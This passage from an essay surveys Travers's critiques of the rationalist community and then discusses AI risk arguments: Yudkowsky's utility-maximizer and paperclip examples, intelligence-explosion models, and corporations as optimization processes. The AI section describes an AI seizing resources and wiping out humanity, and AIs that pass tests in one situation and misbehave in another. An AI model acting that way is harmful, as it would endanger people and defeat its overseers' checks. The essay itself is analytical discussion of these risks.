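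That answer is inadequate, since plenty of people think astrology makes sense. Mathematics would have been a better answer. Anyone can check the proof of the Pythagorean theorem, so the theorem isn't fiction, even though nobody establishes it by measuring triangles. Travers appealed to mathematics in a different comment, and suggested that theologians might have a similar right to talk about things that aren't physical. But theologians lack the agreed way of finding each other's mistakes that mathematicians have. If philosophy is to supply points of view, philosophers need some way of telling good ones from bad ones.

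Travers was right on the narrower point that nobody could observe that people should accept only what evidence supports. The logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s who wanted to reject statements that nobody could verify, had the same problem, because nobody could verify their own principle. A defender can call the demand for evidence a rule instead of a claim and point out how well science has done by following it, but that treats past success as evidence of future success, which is the kind of reasoning the defender set out to justify.

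Yudkowsky had discussed the general problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. He asked why anyone should trust induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Answering that induction has worked so far is circular, because it uses induction to justify induction. He imagined creatures with the opposite habit, who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they stick with a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which is circular in the same way.

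Yudkowsky answered that people can examine their ways of thinking only with the minds they already have, and that they should criticize those ways as hard as they can, exempting nothing. The justification is still circular, but he thought it differed from believing a holy book because the book says it is true. People who examine their own reasoning sometimes find that part of it is bad. For example, they may discover that their memories are unreliable and start keeping notes.

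As mtraven, Travers had accused the community of turning rationality and reductionism into unquestionable dogma. Yudkowsky's post is a good reply to that charge, at least as a statement of what rationalists are supposed to do. But Yudkowsky grants Travers's point about evidence by admitting that no one can justify every method from scratch. He also doesn't settle how many points of view a person should end up with, since someone could reflect as hard as he asks and still decide that they need several.

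Travers enjoyed provoking LessWrong on this subject. In one comment he simply quoted a remark by Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who denied that science has a single method. The remark was that the best education immunizes people against systematic attempts at education, and LessWrong was such an attempt. Travers later explained that he had left out the title of the book, *Farewell to Reason*, because it might not play well in "this Peoria of thought", a reference to the American city that stands for conventional taste.

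### Can rationalists stay out of politics?

Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) gave the best-known reason for keeping political arguments off the site. He argued that our ancestors could die for being on the wrong side of a political argument, so people today argue about the minimum wage as if their lives depended on it. He advised anyone making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from contemporary politics. If the point was about politics itself, they could use Louis XVI as an example. He didn't ask his readers to have no political views, and he later wrote about politics himself. In *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries*, PeerInfinity, Wellthisisaninconvenience and colleagues describe a post in which he argued that voters for either American party usually have more in common with each other than with the politicians they support.

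Travers, as mtraven, agreed that people should probably avoid partisan sniping, but called the goal of avoiding politics naive, since everyone is involved in politics whether they like it or not. Travers saw a strong libertarian bias on the site, and pointed out that replacing politics with markets is itself a political goal. In a later comment, Travers made the "snarky remark" that people who think they are free of politics are in the grip of "one of the more deadly forms of it".

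Travers's remark doesn't really answer Yudkowsky's advice. A teacher who uses the French Revolution as an example to keep a class calm doesn't have to believe they are above politics. The remark applies better to people who mistake their own politics for plain good sense.

Travers dated their writing about rationalism and politics back to 2007. In their 2015 Omniorthogonal post *three forms of antipolitics*, they tried to explain why the mistake appeals to a certain kind of person. The post groups rationalism with libertarianism and with neoreaction, a movement founded by the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who wanted to replace democracy with something like absolute monarchy. Travers thinks all three attract nerds who want the world to work like a board game. In Travers's view, libertarians overemphasize markets and property, rationalists overemphasize objectivity, and neoreactionaries overemphasize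 centralized power. These ideals are incompatible, but people move easily between the movements, and Travers takes this as evidence that the real attraction is a simple set of rules.

People might also drift between the camps because they read the same blogs and work in the same industry. Travers assumes that nerds have something like mild Asperger's, but he offers no evidence for this, and even if true, it wouldn't show that their ideas are wrong. A commenter made a better objection, that democracy is also a simple, formal mechanism for allocating power, and that politicians can game it but can't seem to get rid of it. Travers agreed and added that democracy makes power legitimate.

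Travers admits to being a nerd who is bad at politics and wishes it would go away, and describes arguing with these movements as "a battle with a part of myself". That fits Travers's picture of a person as several agents. Travers is also more generous than the post's diagnosis suggests, allowing that trying to engineer politics away might produce valuable ideas.

In 2018 Alexander divided people into mistake theorists, who see political disagreements as like doctors disagreeing about a diagnosis, and conflict theorists, who see groups with different interests fighting over power. Travers sided with the conflict theorists, partly for personal reasons. Travers wrote that people whose families had been targets of political mass murder were a little impatient with calls for everyone to get along.

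Alexander had said that mistake theorists accept that interests differ, but want them to play out in some formal way that doesn't look like conflict. Travers thought this made no sense, because a lawsuit does less damage than a war but is still a conflict. In Travers's example of a house sale, the seller wants the highest price and the buyer the lowest, and no objective standard determines who deserves the house, but they can still make a deal that leaves both better off. The example puts Travers closer to Alexander than Travers admits, since a sale is a formal way for opposed interests to play out without much of a fight.

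They still disagree about who sets the terms. Another reader observed that two people with equal power may be able to reach a fair compromise by reasoning. But if one of them has just taken the other's house, a compromise that starts from the present situation rewards the theft. Anyone who calls that starting point neutral has taken a side, perhaps without noticing. This is the best argument for Travers's snarky remark, though it doesn't show that unnoticed politics is deadlier than open politics.

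Travers thought this blindness also affected how rationalists understood knowledge. In another comment, Travers complained that individualistic ideologies led rationalists to ignore research on how people think in groups, and recommended *How Institutions Think* by the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Travers asked readers to imagine that beliefs belong to a community or an institution rather than to one person. If that is even partly true, people can't correct all their biases by working on themselves.

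### Travers and the postrationalists

Postrationalists, who are close to the rationalists but find formal reasoning too narrow, though useful, have made some similar objections. *Metarationality* (2017) quotes a LessWrong member's attempt to describe their view fairly. In that account, rationalists hope to make one map of the world accurate by correcting it enough. Metarationalists, as some of these writers call themselves, doubt that anyone can correct a single map well enough or fast enough, so they find it useful to keep several. Travers's points of view serve much the same purpose as these multiple maps, as do the nine patterns for redescribing who is acting. In the comments on *three forms of antipolitics*, Travers granted that the rationalists they knew understood perfectly well that a model has limits, but found them "more in thrall to models than most people".

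Many postrationalists were rationalists before they found its limits, whereas Travers developed his theory of metaphor before the rationalist community existed. Some postrationalists also hold a more radical view of truth than Travers does. They argue that nobody can check a standard of truth without already having one, so people must choose their standards for their usefulness. Travers has said that engineering and medicine, unlike politics, deal with a physical world that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

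*Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous critique, finds three main ideas among these writers. Travers comes closest to the objection to universal laws of thought, having doubted that any simple system of rules is enough for everything. Travers has less in common with the Buddhist objections to the rationalists' negativity and utilitarian style. Travers brought up Buddhism in the argument about introspection, but called themselves "only a dabbler" and soon felt unsure they had described it correctly.

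The last idea is that it can be rational to believe false things. In one version, people should stick to the facts where a mistake would hurt them, and otherwise believe whatever benefits them. Travers treats religious ideas as a mental exercise, and in politics wants people to admit their interests and argue for them. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* describes a reader of Yudkowsky who concludes that society punishes clear thinking, then becomes quieter and more ironic until nobody can tell when they are serious. Travers would probably see this as another way of leaving politics to other people.

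## Goal-maximizing AI and the intelligence explosion

Travers wrote about dangerous AI mostly in passing, in posts about politics and institutions. He was reacting to arguments that came mainly from Yudkowsky and that depend much less on a machine having a mind of its own than science fiction would suggest.

### Optimization without a mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, recalls how he arrived at the idea behind his later views on AI. He had been comparing natural selection, which works blindly, with human intelligence, which looks ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that was neither, a physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by determining whatever had to come before it. He saw that all three were examples of what he called an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". A thermostat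 is a weak example. It keeps a room close to 20 degrees when, unheated, the room might drift anywhere between 0 and 30.

Many researchers had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky thought this wording could confuse people, because the word "goal" makes them imagine somebody wanting something. They then ask whether an AI will be wise enough to choose better goals, or whether it will realize that its goals aren't what the programmers meant. Nobody would ask these questions about the device in the story. Travers had given a similar warning about animate metaphors in 1996. In the terms of Travers's later essay, Yudkowsky was trying elimination, which means describing something without saying that anyone acts.

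He then put the goal back as a piece of mathematics. He pictured an AI that takes in information and sends out instructions. In between, it has a model that predicts what each action might lead to, and a utility function that gives every outcome a score. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × its score)

Suppose the score is the number of paperclips in the world. One factory has an 80 percent chance of making 100 paperclips and another has a 10 percent chance of making 1,000. The expected scores are 80 and 100, so the AI builds the second factory. The calculation would work the same way if the score were the number of cured patients. Yudkowsky concluded that with the right utility function, such a machine could steer the future anywhere. He also concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity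 for no reason, by turning everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

A machine like this could kill people without hating them, because more energy and materials would help it raise almost any score, and people use both.

### Is every mind a utility maximizer?

Readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that minds have to work this way. One of them, Roko, imagined a world with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches the world between them forever. No scoring of the two states explains this behavior. If one state scored higher, the program would stay there, and if the scores were equal, switching would gain nothing. Another reader, Shane, replied that the program maximizes a function that gives 1 to the whole alternating history and 0 to every other history. Roko answered that if whole histories can be scored, every agent is trivially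 a utility maximizer.

Roko was right that a utility function that scores whole histories can fit a person who keeps changing their mind, or even a rock. So saying only that an advanced AI will maximize some utility function predicts nothing. To predict that the AI will take everyone's resources, someone also has to claim that its function rewards something it could get more of by taking them.

Travers's view that agency depends on whether observers need an agent-like model leads to a similar conclusion, though this is an inference, because Travers was writing about agents in general. On that view, "utility maximizer" is also a model, and people should use it when it helps them predict what a machine will do. For example, chess players do well to assume that a strong program will find the best move. Calling this a model doesn't make the danger less real, just as players would not win more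 games by deciding that the program isn't really trying to win.

Yudkowsky never said that all minds fit the model. In the same thread he called humans "hacks" and said he didn't regard them as expected-utility maximizers. The readers disagreed more about what AIs would become. One expected the first AI to be a mass of shortcuts that happened to work, and to keep improving itself with more shortcuts, because working out the best use of its computing time would itself take computing time. Another replied that irrational AIs that run around in circles would sell poorly, so companies wouldn't build many of them.

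But an AI may not need one consistent ranking of outcomes to avoid trading in circles at a loss. The usual argument for needing one is that others could otherwise exploit the AI, as they could exploit the hyperbolic chooser in Ainslie's model, who pays to swap one claim for another and later pays to swap back. The LessWrong post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* describes a rule that prevents this, under which the agent refuses any action that would complete such a loop when combined with its earlier ones. The chooser would then make the first swap and refuse the second, even though on day 9 they would still prefer the smaller payment.

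The post also gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. It never hacks the game or insults its opponent, though either might help it win, and it still plays far better than any human. So a system can be extremely good at something without having preferences about the whole world. The example is less reassuring about an AI that runs a company, because nobody can write out a short list of legal moves for that job.

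### The case for an explosion

The other half of the Singularitarian argument is about speed. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Chalmers later set it out in steps, which the LessWrong post *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"* summarizes. People first build an AI about as intelligent as they are, then a more intelligent one, which Chalmers calls AI+. AI+ is better than people at designing AIs, so it can design a better one than they could, and that one can design a better one still. Chalmers thinks this could happen even if general intelligence is not a single measurable thing, though he also lists obstacles that might prevent it.

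Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to happen suddenly. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he predicted that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself, and that each improvement would set off others until it came near the limits of its hardware. He also argued that such a feedback process "should either flatline or blow up", because steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Phil Goetz, a LessWrong commenter, found this convincing only if nothing in the process counteracts the feedback, which he thought unlikely. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the process could stall if an AI could improve only some parts of itself.

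Much depends on the returns, as a simple model shows. In this model, the first doubling of an AI's ability takes one year, and each later doubling takes a fixed proportion more or less time than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10% less time than the last | 6.5 years | 8.8 years |
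| The same time | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 16 years | 57 years |
| Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years | about a million years |

Growth is explosive in the first two rows. In the second, the AI would get through any number of doublings within ten years if nothing physical stopped it. In the last row, growth is close to flat. The fourth row falls between these extremes, and it doesn't need an exact law of returns, since 5 or 15 percent would also give growth that slows down without stopping. Goetz's doubt therefore seems justified. Still, the AI's ability in the fourth row would multiply by about a thousand in 16 years, which hardly anyone would call slow. It would also be hard to tell early on which row the world was in, since three doublings take 2.7 years in the second row and 3.3 years in the fourth.

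In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson accepted that AI might make the economy grow much faster, as farming and industry had. He objected mainly to the idea that one project could leave everyone else behind. He thought that most progress came from many small innovations, which firms buy and copy from one another, and that a mind works well mostly because it knows many useful things, so a small team with a clever design would still have to acquire all that knowledge. He also distrusted forecasts based on new abstractions, such as the optimization process, that people had not yet tested on familiar cases.

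Yudkowsky put more weight on design and on a few deep insights. His example in *What I Think, If Not Why* was the Bayes net, a compact way of representing how the probabilities of many facts depend on each other. One reply to Hanson in the comments was that the rise could stay local even if it took two years, because projects have been kept secure for that long before, though it is difficult. In a 2013 technical report included in the published debate, Yudkowsky treated the explosion as a question about the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. This brought him closer to Hanson's framing of the problem, but not to Hanson's answer.

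### Travers on hostile systems

Travers approached the danger through systems that already exist. In the 2012 essay on agency, Travers mentioned *The Matrix* and Skynet, the military computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and called science fiction's idea of technology as a single hostile agent a "hoary cliche". That doesn't show that such a machine is impossible. In Omniorthogonal's *Continued elsewhere* (June 2013), Travers announced a Ribbonfarm essay on war, collective agency and killer robots, and described it as a "proto-proto-theory" of "human-hostile systems", a category broad enough to include armies as well as robots.

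*Stray thoughts on neoreaction*, a May 2016 post on Omniorthogonal, applies this idea to the rationalists. Travers thought they and the neoreactionaries both feared a coming catastrophe. The rationalists feared a superintelligent AI that would trample on human values, and the neoreactionaries feared political chaos. Travers replied that the catastrophe had already happened. Writing three days after Holocaust Remembrance Day, Travers had in mind a modern state's murder of people on an industrial scale. Travers wrote that people therefore already had experience with "human-built systems that end up expressing antihuman goals".

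This argument works as a correction to the idea that the danger from AI would be wholly new. It also gives people who worry about AI a reason to study how ordinary institutions came to do such things. Travers didn't offer it as a reason to stop worrying, and it would be a bad one, since one catastrophe doesn't make another less likely.

The next month, Travers discussed an article that blamed Silicon Valley's faults on autistic engineers. Travers disliked the article but agreed that technology companies had too much power over how people communicate, and suggested that a corporation might lack empathy even if none of its employees did.

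Other writers have taken the comparison between corporations and AI further. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* describes a profit-maximizing AI that has been running for a long time. The post suggests that pursuing profit may once have improved people's lives, but was never the same thing as improving them. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang later argued on BuzzFeed that the real danger to civilization was runaway capitalism, not AI. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that the two are alike, but only because both are optimization processes. He wrote that evolution optimizes for reproduction and politics for getting elected, and that humans are an odd case.

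Alexander's explanation greatly weakens Chiang's argument. If corporations are dangerous because they optimize for something other than human welfare, a machine that did the same would be dangerous too. It might be more dangerous, because a corporation relies on human brains, and its employees can refuse an order or talk to a newspaper.

### Would a divided machine be safer?

Travers's doubt that a person is a single agent suggests an objection to Yudkowsky that Travers did not spell out. If even people are loose bundles of competing interests, a complicated machine might be one too. It would then have no single goal to maximize, and its parts might interfere with each other.

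Institutions do fail like this. Travers's essay cites the "Iron Law of Institutions", which holds that people inside an institution put their own rank ahead of its success. An October 2016 post on Omniorthogonal discusses an article about OGAS, a Soviet attempt to build something like the internet. The Soviet Union was supposed to run on a single plan, but ministers, bureaucrats and factory managers opposed the project because it threatened their own interests, and it failed.

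But a system can be dangerous without being unified. Yudkowsky's definition requires only that certain outcomes happen reliably. Natural selection has no self and no foresight, yet bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Nazi Germany, Travers's own example, was full of officials and agencies competing for power, and it still murdered about six million Jews. Rivalry made OGAS fail because the rivals disagreed about whether to build it, but rivalry doesn't protect anyone when the rivals are competing to do the same terrible thing.

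Having many goals wouldn't make a machine safe either. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people take his paperclip maximizer to be "monomaniacally" focused. He said he described a superintelligence with one goal because the results would be the same if it had more. A machine with a hundred goals, such as making paperclips and staples, would still have no reason to leave people alone if none of those goals involved them. His argument is weaker if one of the goals is human survival, since keeping people alive might take only a small share of the machine's resources. But it might keep them alive in conditions they would hate.

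The same essay draws on shard theory, which describes a mind's values as many separate influences that become active in different situations, and extends it to AI agents trained with current methods. These influences resemble Minsky's agents. If AIs are like this, they might be less able to stick to a long and dangerous plan, but they would also be harder to check. Their makers could test an AI in one situation, see nothing wrong, and release it into another where different influences became active.

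Travers's habit of asking who is really acting also bears on the intelligence explosion, though this is again an inference. The phrase "the AI improves itself" leaves out the chip factories, power companies and human researchers that also help to produce a better AI, and the slowest contributor may set the pace. This is closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's, and it fits Travers's complaint that rationalists ignore how people think in groups. However, a company can run thousands of copies of one AI and have them divide up the work, so a whole research community might fit inside a few data centers. The copies would still have to wait for some steps, such as manufacturing new chips. If steps they can't speed up take a fifth of the time needed to improve an AI, the whole process can go at most five times as fast, however quickly the copies think. For an explosion to continue, the AIs would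 have to keep finding ways to shorten those steps too.
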